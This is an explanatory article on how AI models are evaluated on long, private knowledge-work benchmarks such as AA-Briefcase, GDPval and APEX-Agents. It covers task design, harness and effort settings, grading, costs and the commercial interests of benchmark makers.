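# Evaluating AI models on long, private knowledge-work tasks and comparing model generations

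## What these evaluations are and the terms they use

*Knowledge work* is office and professional work whose product is information, such as a financial model or a legal memo. Evaluations of AI on knowledge work give an AI model a project of this kind and grade the spreadsheet, memo or slide deck it produces. Most readers encounter these evaluations as a comparison between two models. For example, on 1 September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 1,694 on a test called AA-Briefcase, 122 points more than the previous release, Claude Fable 5.

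A new model's higher score may well mean that it does office work better than the old one, but that conclusion depends on several conditions. The *tasks* have to resemble work that somebody would pay for, and their *source files* (emails, chat logs, data exports) have to contain the information needed to do it. Both models have to run under the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits during a test. The *grader*, a person or another language model, has to prefer the better *deliverable* for reasons a client would share. The *score* has to combine hundreds of these judgments into one number without losing what mattered, and the *comparison* has to reflect a difference between the models rather than luck or a change in the test.

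The short article that reported the 122 points also includes details that complicate the obvious interpretation. The points are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, was rated 1,685, and Artificial Analysis called it effectively tied with the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was ahead on the quality of its analysis and behind on presentation. It also ran with a *fallback*, which meant that Anthropic's servers passed any request flagged by a safeguard to Opus 5 or the older Opus 4.8. Those models wrote about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis' wider set of tests. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it fits the ratings, and Fable 5.1 now stands at 1,669 on the live leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

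### Basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare different models' results. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four simulated projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The projects come with nearly 2,000 source files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). The files include exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

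The model takes the test as an *agent*, which means it repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until it submits its work. An agent making a board presentation might search the folders for last quarter's figures, run a script that builds the slides, render them as images, notice that a chart covers a heading, and fix it. Agents differ a lot in how much of this they do. When AA-Briefcase launched, Fable 5 looked at rendered pages about 21 times per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks, and often submitted files it had never looked at.

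The *deliverable* is the file or files that the agent hands in. In a sample project that Artificial Analysis published, one deliverable is a market overview in PDF. Graders see only what the agent formally submits, so research that isn't in the file earns no credit.

A *long-horizon task* takes a skilled person hours or weeks, or takes an agent many steps that depend on one another. Building a financial model from a folder of conflicting exports would count, unlike looking up one company's revenue. The label can be misleading for AA-Briefcase. Its projects span several weeks of simulated office life, but the model starts each task afresh, without its earlier submissions, and at launch Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task.

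Artificial Analysis does not publish the 91 tasks, their source files or their *rubrics* (lists of criteria, each marked pass or fail). That makes AA-Briefcase a *private*, or *held-out*, test set, which its owner means to keep out of training data. This is done to reduce the risk of *contamination*, a model's exposure to test tasks, answers or close copies before or during the test. A developer might knowingly or unknowingly train a model on documents that include the answers. Exposure can also happen during a run. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from old freelance projects. It lets agents browse the web, where the finished work is sometimes available, so its makers maintain a list of blocked sites.

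A *model generation* is a release in a developer's series, compared with the release before it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the date of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 122-point difference is between two generations, while the near tie with Opus 5 is between two product lines from the same company, which is often the more useful comparison for a customer. On the live leaderboard, Fable 5.2 has reached 1,781, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from another Anthropic line, is first at 1,811.

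### From exams to work products

Earlier benchmarks were mostly like exams, with questions that are easy to mark and results that are hard to dispute. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 graduate-level questions with ten answer options each. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, while skilled people from outside the field score only 34%, even with web access. AIME 2025 is that year's qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad and has 30 problems with whole-number answers.

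Leading models have largely saturated these question sets. Researchers call a set saturated when every strong model scores near the top, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME under "Legacy Evaluations". It also lists Humanity's Last Exam there, a set of 2,500 questions that its makers intended as the last academic exam AI would need. That exam still left room for improvement, as Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% on it in September. A refined set of 1,000 of its questions still counts for 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, while AA-Briefcase counts for 15%.

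Exams had a second weakness that harder questions could not fix: a model can answer every question about discounted cash flow and still produce an unusable spreadsheet. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025) grades the work product itself. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each consisting of a request and a deliverable. Professionals compared the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The tasks took experts seven hours on average. The best model at launch matched or beat the human version 47.6% of the time, and by February 2026 the top score was 74%.

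GDPval's requests include everything the model needs and little else, which is rare in real work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which the company Mercor published in January 2026, sets 480 banking, consulting and law tasks in 33 simulated offices. Each office has its own mail, chat and calendar and an average of 166 files, many of them irrelevant to the task at hand. The best of eight agents completed 24.0% of the tasks. In June 2026, AA-Briefcase added tasks that follow one another through a multi-week project, and kept all of them private. Fable 5 led at launch but met every rubric criterion on only 3% of tasks.

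| Benchmark | Maker | Tasks | Public tasks | How graders judge the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 | 220 | Experts compare it with a professional's version |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 | 10 | Experts compare it with the original freelancer's version |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 | 480 at launch | A language model checks it against a rubric |
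| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 91 | None (one unscored sample project) | Language models check it against a rubric and compare it with other models' versions |

The length of a "long-horizon" task varies widely between benchmarks. Tasks average 29 hours of human work in the Remote Labor Index, as reported by the freelancers who did them, and under two hours in APEX-Agents. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks require a message rather than a file. That message can be as short as one price-to-earnings ratio, though the agent may have to work through a valuation model to find it. The meaning of "private" can also be unclear. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor's web page for APEX-Agents, makes two statements that are hard to reconcile: that the entire dataset is open source, and that the full task set stays private so that nobody can train models on it.

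Scores on all of these evaluations have risen fast, but the rise is hard to interpret. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents, and a later leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Mercor revised the benchmark between its January launch and these results. When it released the new version in September, it acknowledged that clearer task descriptions had raised scores across the board (Mercor, 2026). Much of the rise from 24% at launch to 82.4% is surely progress, but the two scores can't show how much because they come from different versions of the benchmark.

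### Who produces the results, and what they have at stake

AI developers have the most obvious interest, since they sell the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the two the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards, for approved users.) Such claims are normal on a launch page and deserve little weight without numbers. But developers can also publish results that favor a rival. When OpenAI released GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first. Patwardhan and colleagues had even run Claude through Anthropic's web interface so that it could use its newest file-creation tools.

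Independent evaluators need to be trusted, but they also earn money from the industry they measure. Artificial Analysis charges $417 a month per seat for its standard subscription. Its policy, set out in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, is that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the site. It does invite AI labs to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support", and it disclosed that it had evaluated Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before release, so it had worked with the model's maker before reporting the 122 points. Even under this policy, evaluators still have a reason to please labs, because they need early access to have results ready on launch day. There is little sign of favoritism in this case, since the headline of the September article was that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 despite a price cut. Evaluation has also become a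 large business. Arena, which runs a popular leaderboard based on public votes, reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations, as Constantin (2026) reported in June in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

Firms that sell training data and also publish benchmarks have the most entangled interests. Mercor, for example, ranks its own customers' products. It recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts to help train models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Companies that build AI models supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a figure from The Information cited in a Chinese account, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

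Mercor also sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks, and it advertises how much that data raises scores. Its *Off-the-shelf data* lists 2,620 training tasks under the name "APEX Agents", the same name as the benchmark, along with a dataset called "GDPVal". Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, reported that training on 874 such tasks nearly doubled the APEX-Agents score of an open model that had started at 3.8%. In September Mercor (2026) used 1,928 of the tasks on sale to raise the score of a larger open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29%.

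None of the 874 tasks appears in the benchmark, so this is not contamination in the crude sense. But the same network of experts writes both sets, in the same format and for the same professions, and there is no clear line for what counts as "close copies". The gain may still reflect real skill. Foody and colleagues give an example in which the untrained model assumed a company had complied with tax rules, while the trained one read the relevant sections of the tax code and found that a shareholder had received too much. This is encouraging, but it is a single case chosen by the seller. A similar gain on another firm's tasks would be much better evidence. Until then, a high APEX-Agents score may partly reflect the training tasks a developer bought.

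Like Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI both sell training data and make benchmarks. Scale AI co-made the Remote Labor Index, and Surge AI and Handshake AI each have benchmarks on Artificial Analysis' site. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks. A company that sells training data and makes benchmarks has an obvious commercial reason to keep the two closely aligned.

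The last group is the sites, newsletters and news outlets that collect or repeat scores. They need to be quick and readable, and they usually have no access to the tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 improves on its predecessor at multi-step knowledge work, and correctly attributed the statement to Anthropic. The newsletter item *Claude Debuts Another Opus* repeated results from AA-Briefcase and from "GPTval-AA", a misnaming of GDPval-AA. The mistake is easy to make because Artificial Analysis runs its own versions of other organizations' benchmarks and adds "AA" to their names. In OpenAI's GDPval, human experts compare a model's work with a professional's, whereas in GDPval-AA, language models compare one model's work with another's. Brand and Burnham point out that a GDPval-AA rating cannot be turned into the share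 of tasks on which a model matches a professional, because the comparison includes no human work.

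## Writing tasks that resemble long office projects

### Whose work to test, and who writes the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues used US economic statistics to choose the occupations that GDPval covers. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP, then selected the occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total and do mostly digital work. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks, as listed in a federal database, as digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The tasks are varied, and Brand and Burnham's examples include a price quote for medical equipment, an insurance investigator's report and a government agency's email about a savings plan.

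APEX-Agents covers only three jobs, in banking, consulting and law. Before the tasks were written, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 people in these jobs how they spend their time. They reported spending only 47% of it on the core activities that guided the choice of tasks, so even a perfect score would cover about half of their working time. The rest was meetings, messages, administration, learning and non-productive time.

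AA-Briefcase has four projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, is much broader. It divides the computer-based part of the US economy into 55 subfields and includes about 1,500 tasks. Many of these need specialist engineering or animation software, so the project extends well beyond office work.

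Breadth makes a benchmark more representative of the economy, but it leaves few tasks for any one profession. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, and experts graded the models on a public subset with only five per occupation. The current public version of Agents' Last Exam has 122 tasks, two of them legal. APEX-Agents has 160 legal tasks, so a law firm would learn much more from it. In AA-Briefcase, each project averages about 23 tasks that share one set of files, so a model that handles one company's data exports badly could lose points on many tasks at once. AA-Briefcase also has only four projects, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about knowledge work in general.

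The makers of all these benchmarks recruited experienced professionals. GDPval's task writers averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. At least three people reviewed each GDPval task. AA-Briefcase's task writers come from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, and Artificial Analysis says they developed the tasks over months.

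Experienced task writers don't necessarily produce realistic tasks, because they also respond to what the designer asks for. For APEX-Agents, writers could try a draft on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it to make it harder. Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how unrepresentative of real work this made the tasks. It may also have affected the ranking, since keeping tasks that certain models fail puts those models at a disadvantage. The two leaders at launch, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not among the models that writers could test against. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0%, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.4%. Other explanations are possible, such as GPT-5.2 being newer than GPT-5.

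### Real projects, staged projects and full folders

Agents' Last Exam asks experts for projects they have already finished, which took them days or weeks. This is probably the best protection against tasks that nobody would pay for. But real projects contain confidential data and depend on things that outsiders cannot have. GDPval also builds on real work products, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out work that needs personal information, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people, which are a large part of what makes office work difficult.

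The alternative is to stage a project, as Vidgen and colleagues did for APEX-Agents. They put professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or analyst, and had them carry out an assignment over five to ten days, with one person playing the customer. The teams' emails, research, spreadsheets and slide decks became the "world" in which the agent later works. Of the 33 worlds, 22 involve only fictional companies. The advantage is that the emails and drafts come from people who were trying to get something done, even if the client was imaginary.

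AA-Briefcase mixes real, augmented and synthetic files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which gives no proportions. The files include Slack exports, interview transcripts, market research, board materials and pages from app stores. This mixture lets designers build a folder of realistic size without exposing a real company. It also means that they probably planted some of the contradictions between files, and these may be easier to notice than accidental ones.

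The number of files per task differs greatly between benchmarks. Tasks in GDPval's public subset come with about two reference files on average, and about a third come with none, whereas a single AA-Briefcase task can involve hundreds of files.

Artificial Analysis has some evidence that having to search for information makes the work harder. For every item on its rubrics, it identified the smallest set of files a model must read to pass. The stronger models passed about 55% of the items they could answer from the prompt alone, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Items that require more files may also require harder reasoning, so searching probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

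### How precise to make the request

GDPval's prompts include guidance on where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. To find out how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing such guidance. Human graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the short versions, mainly because the model had trouble working out the context. The experiment covered only one model and used an earlier version of the tasks, but the result suggests that scores on fully specified tasks overstate how well a model would handle a typical request from a manager.

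APEX-Agents combines precise requests with untidy folders. The task that requires a price-to-earnings ratio specifies which share price to use, the date of the financial statements and the number of decimal places. The agent has to find the right documents, but it doesn't have to decide what the client wants.

AA-Briefcase goes further by placing some requirements in the source files. For example, the board's request for figures in euros might appear in a Slack message but not in the task description. At launch, Artificial Analysis found that weaker models mostly failed at basic execution. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable work, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often produced a complete document that overlooked a requirement, sometimes one in the source files.

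The company's public sample, AA-Briefcase Lite, shows what such a task looks like in practice. Its scenario is due diligence, the investigation of a business before a purchase or investment. One of its tasks calls for a market overview, which in due diligence would normally cover the size of the market, its growth and the main competitors. Artificial Analysis delivers each request through a standard template:

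1. The agent reads an overview of the whole scenario, an overview of the current week and then the description of the task.
2. It receives a list of the exact file names to submit. For the market overview, the published example has *market_overview.pdf* and *market_overview.tex*, the source text from which the typesetting program LaTeX produces the PDF.
3. It finds the evidence in two folders, one with material for the whole scenario and one with documents for that week. It has no internet access, so every market figure has to come from these files or from a calculation based on them.
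4. It writes the *.tex* file, converts it to PDF and, if it is careful, looks at the pages.
5. It submits both files for grading, with a short summary.

The request is therefore vague in some respects and exact in others. A manager who asks for a market overview rarely dictates the file name, but a fixed name lets the software collect every model's work automatically. The agent also cannot ask questions, which is a more serious departure from office life. A sensible employee would send a short message to find out, but the agent has to make an assumption and record it in the summary. GDPval and APEX-Agents have the same limitation.

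*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reconstructs 11 projects, such as a refinancing and a drug safety review, from real materials. Simulated clients and reviewers respond to what the agent asks and submits, within a set of facts that experts defined. This is closer to real work, but it makes comparisons harder to control, because models that ask different questions receive different information. The results also depend on the quality of the simulated client.

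### Four meanings of "long"

These benchmarks all describe their tasks as long, but "long" can refer to the hours a person would need, the number of steps an agent takes, the number of files it must combine, or the dependence of later tasks on earlier ones.

Benchmarks most often measure task length by the hours a person would need. GDPval's headline average is 7 hours, but its tasks vary widely in length. Across all 1,320 tasks, the paper gives a mean of 8.63 hours, a median of 4 and a maximum of 605. Most such figures are experts' own estimates, which can be wrong. When Vidgen and colleagues had other professionals do 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, the tasks took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. But hours are only a loose guide to how difficult a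 task is for a model, because some work that takes a person all day, such as reformatting thousands of records, takes a script a few seconds.

The number of steps depends on the agent as much as on the task, so a high count can mean that the task is demanding or that the agent is making little progress. On AA-Briefcase, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 88 turns per task, one of the highest counts at launch, and finished far below the leaders. On APEX-Agents, Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 92 steps and completed 4.0% of the tasks.

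A task may require combining far fewer files than the folder contains. The price-to-earnings task, for example, requires two documents from a world of well over a hundred. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) focuses on the harder case, in which the agent has to work out how files relate to each other, such as which of several versions is current.

Dependence between tasks is the rarest of the four and arguably the most characteristic of a real project, where an analyst who makes a forecast in week two has to base later work on it in week four.

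| Benchmark | Hours for a person | Steps for an agent | Files | Dependence on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 on average, with a median of 4 | No common figure, since models ran in different products | About 2 supplied per task in the public subset | None |
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 on average (estimated) | Up to 250 | 166 per world, many of them irrelevant | None, though tasks share a world |
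| AA-Briefcase | No published estimate | Up to 500 | Hundreds per task; some rubric items need five or more | Tasks follow one story, but each run starts afresh |
| Agents' Last Exam | Days or weeks for the original projects | Capped by time, at five hours per run | Varies with the project | None between tasks |
| DeliverBench | Original projects ran for weeks or months | About 14 subtasks per project, in one continuing session | Source records plus the agent's own earlier files | Strong: the agent builds on its own work |

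AA-Briefcase is long mainly in the number of files. Neither the launch article nor the methodology estimates how long a person would need.

### Separate tasks or one continuous project

Each AA-Briefcase project has two to five tasks per simulated week, and later tasks refer to earlier events. Artificial Analysis still runs each task separately. When a task builds on earlier work, every model may receive the same "base-case" files, which are reference versions of that work.

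Suppose a model uses the wrong growth rate in a week-two revenue forecast, and the week-four board presentation depends on that forecast. In a continuous project, the presentation would also be wrong, however good the model is at presentations. In AA-Briefcase, the mistake affects only the week-two score, because the model can start week four from a sound forecast. The test therefore produces 91 separate results instead of four long runs that a single early error could ruin. Comparisons between two models are also fairer, since both start week four with the same material. *OfficeTown* (2026), which draws 406 tasks from a simulated organization, uses the same approach, starting each attempt in a fresh workspace with only the files the responsible employee would have had when the request arrived.

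The drawback is that AA-Briefcase never requires weeks of continuous work. A model doesn't have to keep notes for its own later use, discover in week four that its own forecast was wrong, or correct five documents after a client changes one number. Picking up a colleague's spreadsheet is a realistic office task, but it's a different skill from maintaining your own. The base-case files may also help a weak model by showing it what good work looks like.

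DeliverBench tests what AA-Briefcase leaves out. The agent keeps its session and files throughout a project, new materials and feedback arrive between 2 and 15 times, and nobody replaces its earlier work with a correct version. Liu and colleagues graded each of the 150 subtasks when the agent submitted it, and the complete package at the end. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the package than on the subtasks, out of 100. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the package, at 65.0. Separate tasks cannot reveal the kind of errors the systems made. In one project, the closing memo and the task register gave different reasons for the current delay. In another, a design decision that had been replaced was still listed as active.

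This is good evidence that success on individual tasks doesn't guarantee a finished project, but the size of the gap is less informative. The final grading includes criteria that the subtask grading lacks, such as whether the files are consistent with each other, so a lower score may partly reflect a stricter test. The sample of eleven projects is also very small.

Some benchmarks fall between separate tasks and one long project. *π-Bench* (2026) gives an assistant 20 sessions with the same simulated user. Fifteen of the tasks are in groups of two or three that share essential information, and the other five are largely independent, so an early error can affect only a few later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments to test whether experience from one helps with the next. Separate tasks are probably still better for comparing two model generations, because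 they give more results per dollar and are less affected by chance. However, they are weak evidence that a model can run a month-long project.

### Realistic tasks and gradable tasks

A realistic request often has no single correct answer, which makes it hard to grade. When realism and ease of grading conflict, Agents' Last Exam favors ease of grading. It calls for a program to check the result wherever possible, and sends a task back for redesign if the only way to score it is to ask a language model whether the result looks right.

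Some tasks can be made verifiable with little change to the work. A factory can cut the same part along many different paths, so the program accepts any path where the cutting tool hits nothing and the finished shape matches the reference. In other cases the redesign changes the nature of the work. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" was too open, so Sun and colleagues recommend asking the agent to reproduce an existing game in different software, which lets a program compare the maps and characters. In the talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), two of the makers present this as a way to make a task verifiable, which it is, but it also means the agent copies a game instead of designing one.

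Office-work benchmarks face the same pressure to choose tasks with checkable results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists sample tasks such as turning a company's annual report into a fixed table and calculating legal fees from a billing register. Both are real work and can be checked. Advising a client on whether to accept a settlement is also real work, but it would be much harder to fit into this format. AA-Briefcase includes open-ended documents such as board presentations and relies on language models to judge their quality. It covers more of what clients care about, but its grades are easier to dispute.

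Agents' Last Exam has also produced figures that seem to contradict each other. Tearsheet's *3 Data points that are resetting expectations for AI, treasury, and payments* reported that the best system, OpenAI's Codex, completed 26.2% of the assignments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* similarly put the figure for AI agents at about one in four. Yet Codex also appears in the makers' results with 0%. The explanation is that 26.2% covers all the public tasks, whereas 0% covers only the hardest of three tiers:

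| Tier | Tasks | Tasks fully passed by Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: current agents can partly complete these | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every subfield | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest tasks | 38 | 0.0% |
| All distinct tasks | 152 | 24.0% |

The overall figure in the current version of the paper is 24.0%, slightly below the one Tearsheet reported. Codex's 0% on the hardest tier counts only tasks it completed in full. With partial credit, it averaged 11.2 out of 100. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero. If they used agents' results to choose the tasks, scores near zero are partly a result of that selection. Their abstract gives 2.6% as the average pass rate on this tier, but in their main results 2.6% is the highest rate any system reached, or one task out of 38.

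These figures are all now out of date. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 152 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads version 1.1 with 45.9%, but the new version seems somewhat easier. With the same harness and effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on it and 38.2% on the earlier set archived in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Perhaps five points of the roughly 22-point rise since GPT-5.5 come from the change of tasks.

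### Whether people do the tasks too

GDPval's score is easy to interpret because it measures how often a model's work was at least as good as an experienced professional's. APEX-Agents used people mainly to check the tasks, and its leaderboard has no human entry. Professionals redid 96 of the tasks to check whether the work was possible and the rubric fair. Vidgen and colleagues found minor problems in 10% of those tasks, fixed them, and looked for the same problems in the rest.

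A common-sense objection to AA-Briefcase is that it launched without a human score and still has none. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by assigning 1,000 points to GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,811 puts it far ahead of that model, but it could still be better or much worse than a competent consultant.

A human baseline would show whether the tasks are possible with the files provided. At launch, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. If professionals did well on these tasks, the low scores would reflect a real weakness in the models, but if they also failed, some of the rubrics may demand things that no reasonable reader would infer from the files. Timing the professionals would supply the missing estimate of human hours, and including their documents in the pairwise comparisons would give them a rating on the same scale as the models.

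The result would depend heavily on who took part. An employee of the simulated company would already know most of what is in the Slack messages, while an outside consultant would have to read them. Professionals also differ in skill, so one person per task would be a weak standard. If a task took a working day, a single attempt at all 91 would take one person over four months. A smaller study, like the one for APEX-Agents, would be enough to find faulty tasks and give a rough idea of human performance.

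Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 doesn't depend on a human baseline, because both models did the same tasks. But a customer deciding whether to have a model write a market overview needs to know whether either model's version is good enough to use, and a ranking of models alone doesn't show that.

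## Running the agent and recording its settings

A model can score higher because it is better, but also because it was run with more tools, more turns or more room to reason. For Claude Opus 5, changing a single setting moved the AA-Briefcase score by almost 500 points, about four times the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### What happens in one run

A run takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated Linux computer in the cloud. Artificial Analysis builds it from the files for the relevant week of the project and installs the software an analyst would need, such as Python and the office suite LibreOffice. The source files are read-only, so the agent has to copy a messy spreadsheet before cleaning it up.

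Stirrup, an open-source harness from Artificial Analysis, then sends the model its instructions and gives it four tools for running commands and code, viewing an image, submitting the finished work, and giving up on the task. Models that can't process images don't get the image tool, so they can't directly check what a slide looks like.

The agent works in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a message, usually containing a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. An agent working on a revenue forecast might list the folders in its first turn, open a sales export in its second, and find conflicting figures in two sheets in its third. Stirrup stops any command that takes longer than 20 minutes. Each command starts afresh, so an agent that changes folders in one command will be back in the original folder for the next. The instructions explain this at length, presumably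 because agents often get it wrong.

The agent has up to 500 turns per task, which seems generous, since even Opus 5 at its highest effort setting averaged 103. When the agent finishes, it submits a short summary and the location of each deliverable, and the software checks that those files exist. If the agent concludes the task is impossible, it can give up and state a reason, though it is instructed not to do this just because the work is difficult.

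Each model gets only one run per task. A model's work varies from run to run, so repeated runs would give a steadier score, but they would also be expensive. Artificial Analysis reported in July that Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task. At that rate, one run of all 91 tasks costs about $2,000, and five would cost about $10,000.

### How much the harness matters

Artificial Analysis runs every model in Stirrup, so a difference between two scores is more likely to come from the models. But few customers use Stirrup. Many use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, harnesses that the developers built for their own models. Agents' Last Exam tests models in these products, so its results are closer to what a customer would get. However, if Codex with GPT-5.5 beats Claude Code with Fable 5, either the model or the product could be responsible.

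A harness involves many small decisions, as two versions of the Legal Agent Benchmark show. Harvey, a legal software company, publishes the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version with a harness called Stirrup. Harvey gives agents ready-made scripts for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, whereas Artificial Analysis gives them only general tools. Stirrup condenses the agent's history when it gets long, which Harvey's setup did not do. Harvey also accepts files with slightly wrong names, while Artificial Analysis treats them as missing and notes that this can lower scores. Because of these differences, a model could earn different scores in the two versions even if its legal reasoning were equally good in both.

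Tests by the same company also run under different conditions. GDPval-AA uses Stirrup too, but its agents can search the web and have 250 turns, up from 100 before June 2026.

### Effort settings

An *effort setting* controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports AA-Briefcase results for all five of the model's settings, though it gives cost, time and turns only for the top three:

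| Effort | AA-Briefcase score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,223 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medium | 1,470 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| High | 1,606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Xhigh | 1,693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Max | 1,720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

Fable 5 scored 1,574 in the same comparison. Opus 5 scored 146 points higher at max effort, 104 points lower at medium, and 351 points lower at low. The headline that Opus 5 was the new leader in knowledge work was true, but a customer who used it at medium effort to save money would have had a lower-scoring model than Fable 5.

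The gains get smaller at higher settings. Going from low to medium added 247 points, while going from xhigh to max added 27 and raised the cost by about 25%. The highest setting also isn't necessarily the best. On version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis lists xhigh, not max, as the best setting for Fable 5.1, though the two could be tied or the difference could be due to chance.

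Effort settings can also cancel out the difference between two releases. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Fable 5.2 scores 1,676 at high effort, nearly the same as Fable 5.1's 1,669 at max effort. A comparison of generations should therefore use the same effort setting for both models, or at least state that the settings differ.

Matching setting names is not enough when the models come from different companies, because "medium" has no standard meaning. In its September article on Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis counted the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that models generated across the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 generated 13.1 million at low effort and 143.7 million at max. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generated 12 million at medium effort, slightly fewer than Fable 5.1 at low. Cost per task is usually a better basis than setting names for comparing models from different developers.

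### What a task costs and how long it takes

At launch, the average cost of an AA-Briefcase task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5, roughly 800 times as much. Artificial Analysis calculates this cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model uses by the price per token. Writing more doesn't guarantee better work. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 146,000 tokens per task, slightly more than Fable 5, but scored about 720 points lower.

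Most of the cost of an expensive run comes from text the model reads. An agent's earlier messages and results go back to the model at every turn, so by turn 80 the model has received the first file it opened dozens of times. Providers store this repeated text in a *cache* and charge much less for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5's launch prices per million tokens as $50 for text the model writes, $10 for new text it reads and $1 for text it reads from the cache.

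These details help to explain a strange change in the figures. Artificial Analysis put the cost of a Fable 5 task at more than $31 in June and at $22.30 in July, a fall of at least 28%. The July article doesn't give a reason, but some explanations can be ruled out or made unlikely:

- The price per token did not fall. The September article gives the same prices for Fable 5 as the one in June.
- A general change in how Artificial Analysis calculates costs is unlikely. On the Intelligence Index, the cost of a Fable 5 task fell from $3.25 on 16 June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), to $2.75 on 17 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Over the same month, Claude Opus 4.8 went from $1.78 to $1.80, and GPT-5.5 stayed at $0.99.
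- Greater use of a cheaper fallback model is also unlikely. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, so it would have had to take over more than half of the work to save 28%.

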